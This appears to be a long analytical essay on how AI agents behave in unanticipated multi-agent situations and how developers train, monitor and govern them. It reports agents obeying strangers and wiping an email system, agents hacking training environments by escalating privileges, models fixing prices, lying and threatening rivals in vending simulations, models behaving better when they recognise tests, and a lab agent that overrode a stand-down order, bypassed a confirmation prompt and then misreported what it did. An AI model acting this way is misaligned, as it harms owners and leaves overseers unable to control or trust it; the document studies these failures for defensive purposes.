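An agent that asks for instructions also has to know whom to ask. In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server, and computers the agents could largely control. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had an owner who had set it up, but other people could write to it too.

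One researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher to approve this, checked once more, and then wiped its email software. The owner had to reinstall everything by hand, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash asked before taking a drastic step, but it asked someone with no authority over the owner's email.

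Other agents also did much of what strangers requested. Two of them listed and transferred files for someone who gave no reason. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the email itself.

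Ash also had trouble verifying its owner's identity. When a researcher took the owner's display name, Ash noticed that the account was different and refused to cooperate. But when the same researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory files.

In another case, the stranger had a fair complaint. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash offered to remove his name, which seems proportionate, but he rejected the offer and kept demanding more. Ash removed the researchers' details from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. It declared more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, yet answered whenever someone new wrote. After more than an hour, the owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash, and it agreed at once to stay. Obeying only the owner would have prevented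 the escalation, but it could have meant ignoring a reasonable request to take down a name.

Written guidance does not fully settle who counts as a principal here. Askell and colleagues define users by their role in a conversation, so a stranger in a shared chat could arguably be a user, whose requests carry weight, or a third party, whose requests do not. An owner could settle this by listing whose instructions the agent should follow and on which matters.

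The participants were trying to cause failures, and Shapira and colleagues ignored the software makers' advice not to let untrusted people message the agents. The study therefore shows what can go wrong but not how often. Even agents that were supposed to work independently often asked their owners for detailed instructions, so the same agents could ask too much about routine work and too little before doing serious damage.

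### An ethics for agents

Gabriel and colleagues suggest that oversight could start from the principle that an agent may not do anything its user could not legally do. This principle is simple and draws on a large body of existing law. They recognise that the law is sometimes ambiguous or does not cover a case, such as when an anxious person describes symptoms to an assistant. General health information is helpful, but a tailored diagnosis could do harm because the assistant misses subtle signs that a doctor would notice. They therefore want agents to respect social norms and users' long-term wellbeing, as well as the intentions of users and developers.

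The legal test would have ruled out the attack on Hugging Face, but it generally allows the restaurant tables case and a pricing program that matches a rival's public prices. A more useful test might be whether people would accept the act from someone who could do it as quickly and as often as an agent can, but adopting that test is a new choice that somebody has to make.

Gabriel and colleagues also call for tests that resemble real use, secure permission systems, and technical standards for agents that deal with one another. A standard requiring the seller's agent to name the first price could help Ana and Ben more than better judgment on either side.

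## Training agents for situations nobody has listed

A rule that sellers name the first price would end the bicycle deadlock, but someone could write that rule only after noticing the deadlock. Developers also want agents to behave well in encounters that nobody has described yet, and there are far too many to train for one by one.

### Too many combinations to rehearse

Suppose the people and businesses in one city use 20 kinds of AI agent. Different kinds can be combined into 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 15,504 groups of five. If each agent could have any one of ten instructions, each pair would have 100 versions and each group of five would have 100,000.

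| Size of group | Groups | Groups with ten possible instructions per agent | New groups if a 21st kind of agent appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 19,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,140,000 | 190 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 1,550,400,000 | 4,845 |

At one cent per simulation, running every version of every group of five once would cost about $15.5 million. The table also leaves out groups that contain several copies of the same agent, like the three that fought over one program. Allowing copies raises the number of groups of five from 15,504 to 42,504.

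Testing a random sample helps only with common problems. If 1% of the 15,504 groups misbehave, a test of 1,000 groups will almost certainly include some of them. If only one group misbehaves, the sample has about a 6% chance of including it.

The task is easier than these figures suggest, because many combinations pose the same problem. Two shopping agents that each wait for the other to name a price are stuck in the same way whichever companies made them. An agent that learned to get out of one such deadlock might get out of thousands of others. Machine learning researchers call it generalisation when a system behaves suitably in cases that differ from its training examples. Developers have at least four ways to encourage it.

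### Scenarios written from principles

A developer can give a language model a list of principles and have it describe thousands of situations where those principles matter, along with a good response to each. The developer then trains another model on the results. Generating the examples this way costs little, and the model can vary the people, setting and stakes much faster than human writers could. Ideally, the trained model learns how a principle applies across settings. It might learn, for example, that an order from a stranger's agent carries no authority, whether it arrives by email, on a message board or in a file name.

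The method is weakest for situations that existing norms never anticipated. A model that writes scenarios draws on what people have already written, so it is more likely to produce another forged email than a new kind of encounter between machines. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. If the principles don't settle a case, the model writing the scenarios still has to supply a "good" response. It then answers an open question that no person has considered, and training spreads that answer to every copy of the new model.

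In tests set in invented workplaces, AI models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But when researchers used Petri, an open-source testing tool, to simulate other deployments where a failure could do harm, they still found concerning behaviour. This shows that good results on known scenarios are a poor guide to how models behave in others. It doesn't show how common the concerning behaviour is, because the researchers were looking for failures.

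### Worlds populated by other agents

Agents can also learn by dealing with one another in a simulated world. The developer supplies the world, the other agents and a score, and each agent learns which ways of treating the others raise its score. Agents seem to need this kind of practice. Anthropic finds that they work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody is in charge.

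The main early test of such training was Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in 2021. It contains a range of small game worlds, including one where players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and everyone would rather eat than clean. Developers may train their agents in these worlds however they like, but the test adds players the agents have never met. An agent might join a group that already does all the cleaning, or find that newcomers to its own group do none. Agents that had done well with familiar partners often did much worse with strangers, because they had learned their partners' habits but little about cooperation in general.

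*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a newer test that uses worlds described in words. In this contest, people built agents from language models, and the organisers placed them in unfamiliar negotiations and group projects. The agents were still far from cooperating reliably, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Because the contest compared ways of building agents on top of a language model, its results are better evidence of what current models can do with unfamiliar partners than of how to train them.

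Simulated partners also have limits that more practice won't remove. An agent can learn only from the kinds of partners someone built into the simulation, and the score may reward conduct people would object to, as happened in the price-fixing experiments.

### Environments that get harder

A third approach has a program build the practice environments. If it builds them at random, most will be too easy to teach anything. If it tries to make the agent fail, it will soon produce tasks that nobody could do. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a solution in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their system trains two agents on each maze and rewards the maze-builder for the gap between their scores:

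regret = score of the second agent − score of the agent in training

The regret is 0 if a maze is impossible, because both agents score 0, or if it is easy, because both score 1. If the second agent scores 0.9 and the agent in training scores 0.2, the regret is 0.7, so the builder gains from mazes that are hard for the agent in training but possible to solve. As that agent improves, the builder has to make more complex mazes. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes.

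Training in varied environments can also help agents deal with unfamiliar partners. For *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that can generate billions of solvable cooperation problems, including kitchen layouts for a game in which two cooks share the work. Their agents practised with only one partner but in a constantly changing set of kitchens. They cooperated better with real people than agents trained by competing methods, apparently because they had learned general habits such as keeping out of the other cook's way. Because both cooks want the meal finished, this is encouraging evidence about miscoordination but little evidence about conflict, where partners want different things.

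A generator can vary only what its designers let it vary. One that moves walls and ovens will never produce a dispute about whether an agent may give up its user's request. The regret formula also needs a score, and nobody has decided how to score whether Ana's agent treats Ben's properly.

Even in ordinary tasks, the score can be wrong. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had more privileges than it should have, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The training system rewarded this as a success. In another task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to access the original, copied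 it and earned the reward.

OpenAI found that probing of this kind increased over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The company tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Generating more tasks automatically would presumably produce more broken ones. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

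### Learning what a rule is for

The fourth method trains a model to reason about a rule before it acts. In a version called deliberative alignment, developers give a model written principles and have it use them to work through cases. They keep the examples of good reasoning, remove the written principles, and train the model to reason the same way from memory. Further training rewards answers that fit the principles.

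The apparent reason for an act seems to affect what a model learns from it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention ethics, yet the model afterwards gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The researchers also trained a model on the same code but changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model showed almost none of this behaviour. Since the code was the same, the behaviour seems to have depended on whether the training examples showed a user being deceived or helped.

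The result supports training agents on reasons as well as acts, but it involves a bad lesson that spread too widely, and a good lesson may not spread as easily. An agent can also use reasoning about a rule's purpose to get around the rule, as the agent in Matter's experiment did when it excused its own fake package. Such reasoning doesn't help when the people who made the rule never settled its purpose, as with Hart's toy car.

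### Keeping a whole class out of training

To find out whether any of these methods works in unlisted cases, developers need a held-out test, which uses situations or partners kept out of training. Suppose a developer has 1,000 scenarios, 100 in each of ten classes such as price negotiations, shared budgets and contradictory orders. If the developer sets aside 100 scenarios at random, nearly all will closely resemble scenarios in the training set, so the agent can pass by imitation. If the developer instead removes all 100 scenarios about contradictory orders, trains on the other nine classes and tests on the missing one, a good result is much better evidence of generalisation.

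Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research. They trained two OpenAI models to reason from principles prohibiting covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments.

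| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is a roughly thirtyfold reduction in settings the models had not trained on, and it is some of the best evidence that a broad disposition can carry over. The remaining rate is still significant for an agent in wide use, since 0.4% of a million comparable tasks is 4,000. The test also introduced no new norms. Hiding something from a user is wrong in all 26 evaluations, and the principles clearly prohibited it, so the experiment did not test whether a model can find acceptable conduct in situations the principles don't cover.

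If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same reasoning applies to classes of situation, but there are far fewer of them to test. If an agent passes in all ten held-out classes, the share of classes in which it would fail could still be about 26%, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Running each class another thousand times would not reduce that figure. The calculation also assumes that the ten classes are a random sample of all those the agent will meet, which they can't be, because somebody had to think of them.

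### A habit of collaboration that spread too far

The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026 was, in effect, an accidental test of the models in a situation that OpenAI says was outside the range they usually trained on. OpenAI trains its models to launch a few helper agents, divide a task among them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. On the board, agents with separate tasks communicated through a software store instead.

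The agents kept working together in the new situation but did not keep to the limits on doing so. During training, agents often left notes only as reminders to themselves, until another agent found one and realised that other agents were there. OpenAI found that over one training run the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

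Anderson goes further and writes that OpenAI believes training agents as subordinates played an important part in making them defer to other agents. In its published account of the incident, OpenAI links multi-agent training only to the unauthorised communication, and describes the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals as a separate pattern. Training as subordinates would plausibly explain that pattern too, since a helper agent succeeds by doing what another agent tells it, but OpenAI's account does not establish the connection.

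How a developer divides rewards among agents could also affect their behavior. Suppose five agents each earn a point for a correct answer, and one can give up its own point to run an experiment that lets two others succeed. The volunteer loses a point if each agent receives only its own score, but gains one if each receives the group's total, which rises by two and falls by one. An agent trained on group totals might therefore learn to make sacrifices for its peers and keep making them in a test where agents are scored individually. This would fit the behavior of the agents that ruined their own chances in order to help others on the board, but it remains a conjecture.

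OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to keep to their original task when they come across persuasive peer agents or exposed passwords. The hard part will be teaching this without making agents ignore useful facts from peers.

### Lies and cartels in a vending business

Anthropic's models may show the effect of training in the other direction. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machine businesses. They buy stock, set prices and can write to their rivals. According to Anderson, Claude models began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic added training to make them resistant to adversarial agents. He reports that Anthropic blamed this training and other training specific to business, and that the behaviour disappeared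 when the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. It no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, both of which Andon Labs had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

The change may have had another drawback. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi's commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, notes that the model got somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations and resisting prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. Zvi thinks the missing training is the likely reason. If he is right, that training had made the model harder to cheat but also more willing to cheat others.

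The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, invented a competing quote to get a better price from a supplier, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could control the rival's prices. It was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Then Claude Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

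It is therefore hard to say how much the original training caused the behaviour. Successive models differ in many ways, so comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 does not isolate the effect of that training. A controlled experiment would train two copies of a model identically except for the suspect material. The behaviour's return could mean that similar training was reintroduced, or that a model good at pursuing profit finds these tactics by itself.

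Anderson expects each way of training agents together to have its own side effects. Agents that share a goal may defer too much or collude. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions may exaggerate them, or hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. Competition may produce agents that exploit others, and agents that have learned to resist manipulation may also become harder for people to correct. Anderson doubts that adding another model to penalise bad conduct would solve this, because as long as the conduct earns a high score, agents have a reason to learn a subtler form of it.

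### Models that recognise a test

Before fixing prices, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it. It then reasoned that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", so it had identified the setting as a simulation. Perhaps it would have fixed prices in a real business too, or perhaps it treated the cartel as a move in a game, the way an honest person bluffs at poker.

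A more common concern is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues found that their models' reasoning often mentioned the possibility of an alignment test. The models took covert actions less often when the researchers experimentally raised this awareness, and more often when they lowered it. Some of the improvement in their results may therefore come from models recognising tests better.

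Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises some of them as tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 0.5% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work. The measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%. If the model never suspects a test in actual use, the rate there is 10%. More tests of the same kind would make the 2.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

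The same problem affects training. If every practice scenario about a suspicious order from another agent looks artificial, a model that behaves well only when a situation looks artificial can still earn its reward. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of evaluations limits what alignment tests reveal about how its behaviour generalises. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use Astra with tools.

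### Whether a fixed training set can be enough

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the usual way of building AI cannot prepare it for a world that adapts. Developers train a model on a fixed collection of text, adjust it with a frozen scoring model, and judge it on fixed tests, none of which reacts to what the model does. In the standard mathematics of such training, the probability of the next situation depends only on the present situation and the agent's action. Once the agent is in use, that probability also depends on how the agent generally behaves, because people, institutions and other programs have noticed its behavior and changed their own. Even a system that could solve every problem in a fixed world would lack information about how the world responds to it.

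This seems right as a statement about data. Trivedi and colleagues themselves expect the usual methods to keep working in narrow fields, and they object mainly to using them where an agent's success depends on how others react. They want tests in which the other parties adapt, and they want developers to treat institutions as part of the design.

The best reply is that good conduct often doesn't require predicting how others will react. An agent can refuse orders from strangers, tell its user about a conflict and stop at a spending limit whether or not restaurants have started to overbook. The anti-scheming results suggest that training can instil at least some dispositions of this kind and that they persist in new settings, but the message board example suggests that unwanted dispositions can persist too.

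Other developers can also exploit an agent's disposition. In the game of chicken between the Rust and Go agents, suppose the Go agent has learned always to stand down. This avoids a fight with any rival. But once the Rust agent's developer notices, the Rust agent can always continue and collect 3 while the Go agent gets 1. If the Go agent's developer then trains it to continue too, the two agents will again wreck each other's work. Training with partners that adapt would reveal this weakness before release, but such competitive practice may also encourage lies and cartels.

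A fixed training set therefore suits some lessons better than others. A booking assistant can learn before release not to hold tables its user will never need, and that lesson should stay useful however restaurants respond. But its developers can only find out after release what deposit restaurants will demand, and whether they will start to turn away bookings made by machines.

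## Detecting unanticipated situations early

An unforeseen situation often does less harm when a system's developers notice it early. A program can help them by flagging inputs that look unlike the system's training data. Engineers call this novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection.

### Scoring what looks unfamiliar

A novelty detector turns each session into numbers, measures how far those numbers are from the training examples, and raises an alarm if the distance reaches a threshold. Suppose people in the training records took 20 messages on average to agree on a price, with a standard deviation of 8. A very simple detector could score each negotiation by how many standard deviations it is above the average:

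score = (messages so far − 20) / 8

With a threshold of 5, the alarm for Ana's bicycle would go off at the 60th message, long before the 900th. But this works only because somebody thought to count messages. For text, a model can convert each message into several hundred numbers that reflect its meaning, and the detector can then measure how far those numbers are from those of the most similar training examples.

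To choose the threshold, the developer can run the detector on 100,000 ordinary sessions from outside the training data and pick the score that only 100 of them exceed. The false-alarm rate is then about 0.1%, as long as ordinary sessions don't change.

Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show that a system may be unable to handle an input for different reasons. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its designers planned for. It may meet a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training pictures. Or it may meet a sign that the training pictures included but the model failed to learn. A detector that only measures distance from the training data would probably miss the last case, because the picture is similar to that data.

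### A guaranteed false-alarm rate

Checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests for a change every day, and each test independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 63%. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, designed a method for robots that keeps the chance below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts:

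1. Set aside some past episodes, such as an aircraft's earlier trips along a runway.
2. Pair each new episode with a random one from this set, and hide which is which.
3. Have a small neural network guess which of the two is newer.
4. Start a score at 1. Multiply it by about 1.46 after each correct guess and by about 0.54 after each wrong one.
5. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 100.

If nothing has changed, even a good network can only guess, so it is right half the time. The average multiplier is then (1.46 + 0.54)/2 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with one euro and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 euros. Likewise, if there is no shift, the chance that the score ever reaches C is at most 1/C.

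If conditions have changed, the network can learn to tell new episodes from old ones, and the score grows quickly. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to set off the alarm. At the average growth rate, a network that is right 80% of the time takes about 26 episodes to set it off. But if the network is right less than about 62% of the time, the score tends to shrink, so a slight shift may never set off the alarm.

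Luo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steered by camera and on a small robot in a laboratory. It detected worsening conditions up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method, and gave a warning before a failure. Watching the inputs can give earlier warning than watching performance, because conditions can worsen for some time before performance drops.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed shifts, and the method is for detecting gradual changes over many similar episodes. It might show that Ana's agent now meets more machines than it did last month, but not that a particular conversation has gone wrong. A real shift can also be harmless, so a shopping service might get a correct alarm every December even though nothing is wrong.

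### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Individual harmful sessions are harder to find because they are rare. Suppose a company's agents handle 10 million sessions a day, 10 of which are both new and harmful, and a detector flags 9 of those 10.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Harmful sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
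| 0.001% | 100 | 9 | 8% |

At 0.1%, reviewers would need to read about 1,100 alarms to find each harmful session. At five minutes per alarm, this would take about 140 people working six hours a day. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but in practice it would also miss more harmful sessions, which the table doesn't account for. Many false alarms would be for sessions that really are new, since people often make unusual but harmless requests.

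*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how people who review at this volume start to trust the automated result, get tired of repeated requests and eventually approve by reflex. Reviewers who have dismissed a long run of alarms are unlikely to read the next one carefully.

A second automatic check can help. If it keeps 90% of the harmful sessions and only 1% of the false alarms, about 108 sessions remain, 8 of them harmful, and two people can read them all in a day. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if both run on the same model. Grouping similar alarms also saves time. If 4,000 of them come from a change to one airline's website, a reviewer can dismiss the group after reading a few.

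Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and limiting each reviewer's workload. When alarms exceed the limit, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. It can also plant known failures among the alarms and count how many the reviewers catch. A low catch rate would show that the review is not working, but a high one would be weaker evidence that it is, because somebody already knows about the kinds of failure being planted.

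### Watching sequences and several agents together

A detector that examines one message at a time will miss situations in which every message looks ordinary but the combination is new. Each of the 900 messages about Ana's bicycle was polite and on topic. Flagging every new combination wouldn't work either, because nearly every long task would set off an alarm. With 100 kinds of step, there are 10 billion possible sequences of five steps, so most have never occurred.

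*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes checking each step an agent takes against explicit rules about the steps before it. Reading a customer database or emailing another company may be fine, but an email sent after reading the database could be a leak. Ordinary access permissions cannot express such a rule, because an agent with both permissions may use them in any order.

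In their scheme, a program outside the agent intercepts each action before it happens. Each rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes, and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The rule returns a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break it. If the rules return π₁, π₂ and so on, the program combines them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

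The program combines the rules' results into a single value, v, and uses it to decide whether to let the action proceed, pause it for a person's approval or block it. Combining many rules can cause trouble. If 50 rules each return 2%, v is about 64%, so the program might block an action that no single rule would have stopped.

The shared record matters when a violation involves more than one agent. Banks often separate staff who advise on company takeovers from staff who trade shares, so that traders cannot profit from secrets. Suppose each side has its own agent. The advisory agent reads about an unannounced deal and then asks the trading agent for help with a task. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, but the reply may combine information that the bank had to keep apart. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, reading the deal file adds a tag to the shared record. When the advisory agent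 then tries to contact the trading side, the information-barrier rule finds the tag, returns 1 and stops the request.

The proposal is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments and comes partly from Kyvvu, a company developing such a system. Kyvvu's shared record can lag slightly behind events, so it might miss a violation when many agents act at once.

A more basic limit is that someone has to define the barrier first. Rules on sequences can catch an unfamiliar route to an already recognised harm, but the restaurant assistants would break none of them because nobody had written a rule about surplus bookings. Finding that problem requires adding up bookings across many agents. A booking platform that counted how many tables each diner held for the same evening would probably notice it within days. Reid and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for markets, such as looking for sellers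 whose prices repeatedly move together.

### Agent identities and shared logs

Such totals mean little unless the platform's operator knows who owns each agent. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is roughly 88 agents per owner, so apparent agreement among many agents may come from one person.

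Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identity and linking it to an accountable owner. An identity for the model alone would not be enough in a case like Anthropic's migration experiment, where all three copies ran on the same model and an investigator would need to know which copy had disabled which account. The investigator would also need all three logs to see that three users had asked for different things, because each log on its own shows only an agent under attack.

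Logs should also record where information came from. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and files, an agent running on the model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them the list did not exist. A record of who created the file, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

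When agents belong to different companies, each company can sign its part of a shared log with a cryptographic key. The signature stops the company from later denying what it recorded, but does not prove that the record is true. Even a complete log may not identify a culprit, because some harms come from many actions that were each reasonable.

These records reduce privacy. Ana's log would contain the lowest price she would accept and probably her address, and a lasting identity would let others connect her purchases across shops. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an audit log contains the data it is supposed to protect. They suggest keeping a basic record of steps and decisions available for audits, while restricting the full content to investigators. But even the basic record can be revealing, for example by showing that someone's agent contacted a cancer clinic. And if a company deletes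 the full content early, it may lose what it needs to understand a new kind of incident, since nobody could have known which details would matter.

Organisations can sometimes share patterns without sharing the underlying records. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection without exchanging customer data. This is encouraging, though the banks already knew who their customers were and had a clear idea of what counted as fraud.

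### An unauthorised installation in a university lab

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs an incident that followed an ordinary message. A laboratory at the University of Cincinnati used six agents, including a main agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and an oversight agent on Claude Opus 4.6. The main agent recommended installing a new software tool immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The oversight agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the instruction.

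Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and asked for any insights from the day. The main agent presented the tool as the answer to that day's technical problems. The reply was "continué", meaning "keep talking", but the agent treated it as approval. It bypassed a confirmation prompt, installed 107 components and overwrote the register of the laboratory's original 17. It then installed a program for the whole machine and tried a command that required administrator rights, which the machine blocked. Twelve minutes after sharing the thread, the head of the laboratory noticed and told the agent to stop.

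The oversight agent was well placed to catch the damage because it ran on a different model, had not seen the thread and could inspect the system directly. In a routine review about 18 hours later, it found and removed the machine-wide program. But it missed the 107 components and the overwritten register, which were found only in a thorough check on the third day. Comparing the components folder with its earlier state would have revealed the problem, since the folder had grown from 17 entries to 124.

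The main agent's account of the incident also changed. It first reported, without being asked, that the installation had failed because another program was missing, and that the laboratory needed a better way to manage such programs. Under structured questioning, it said it had overridden a direct order and taken an ambiguous word as permission. The logs support the later account much better, though the questions may have shaped it. Cuadros and Maiga therefore rely on the logs for what happened, and treat both accounts as the agent's output rather than as evidence of how it reached its decision.

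This is a single case, and one author built the system and took part in the events. The agent had very broad access and conflicting instructions to ask when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". It also favoured the tool before it saw the thread, so the thread may have had no effect. Still, a novelty detector would have been unlikely to flag an article about software. A rule that blocked the installation after a refusal would have stopped it, and Cuadros and Maiga recommend storing refusals as enforced rules instead of messages that an agent can override.

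### Staged release

A developer can release an agent to a few users before everyone else, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business in its own office. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic improved the system, and it did much better there. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The first trial had exposed faults at little cost, but the improved system's success in Anthropic's office was a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

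Small trials are particularly bad at revealing problems between agents. Suppose a harmful situation would occur 10 times a day at full release. If it involves only one agent, a trial with a random 1% of users should produce about one case every 10 days. If it requires two of the developer's agents to meet, only 1% of 1% of those encounters will occur in the trial, or about one case every 1,000 days.

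Releasing the agent to everyone in one city would be a better way to detect such situations. If the city had 1% of all users and they dealt mainly with one another, the trial should again produce a case about every 10 days. The trial would also give local restaurants a reason to respond.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops activity when some measure passes a limit, so it can help in an unforeseen situation even if nobody understands the cause. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced pauses for individual shares, and later replaced them with bands that prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. They also tightened the rules for stopping the whole market, which now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

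The evidence on whether trading pauses help is mixed. The five-second pause in 2010 came just before prices steadied. The new market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But on August 24, 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to value funds that held those shares. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the breaker could stop them. Nobody can observe what would have happened on any of these days without a pause.

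For AI agents, the idea is mostly still a proposal. Reid and colleagues suggest several levels of response, from limiting how fast agents can act to pausing a whole platform, with the exact limits kept secret so that agents cannot exploit them. A simple version could cap the number of messages per negotiation or tables per diner. But agents often work across many platforms, and no organisation can stop them all. It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for losses caused by stopping them.

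### Near misses and incident reports

In December 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about their approach to the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

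Two years later, the United States set up a national reporting system for such near misses. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes names from the reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The reports have led to many warnings about particular hazards, which is good evidence that the system finds problems. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is also a poor measure of how often a problem occurs.

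AI has nothing comparable for near misses. Reid and colleagues find that the main public collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, record harms only once they are public. They therefore contain dramatic cases, such as a coding agent deleting a company's live database, but few of the odd failures that companies discover and fix privately. Companies have little reason to publish these failures because doing so could damage their reputations. So there is little evidence that AI incident reporting prevents harm, although the public cases have clearly helped researchers study such harm.

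Reporting can fail even inside one company, as when OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' early notes. Agents' own reports don't seem to be an adequate substitute, since the agents that left OpenAI's message board stayed silent and the first report in Cincinnati was misleading. A fixed form might help if it recorded what the agent changed, who approved the change and whether anyone had refused it before.

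### Three tiers of governance

Who can use these tools depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues, whose study does not represent government policy, distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It deployed every agent | A company's internal help desk |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | An agreement or a platform | An online marketplace |
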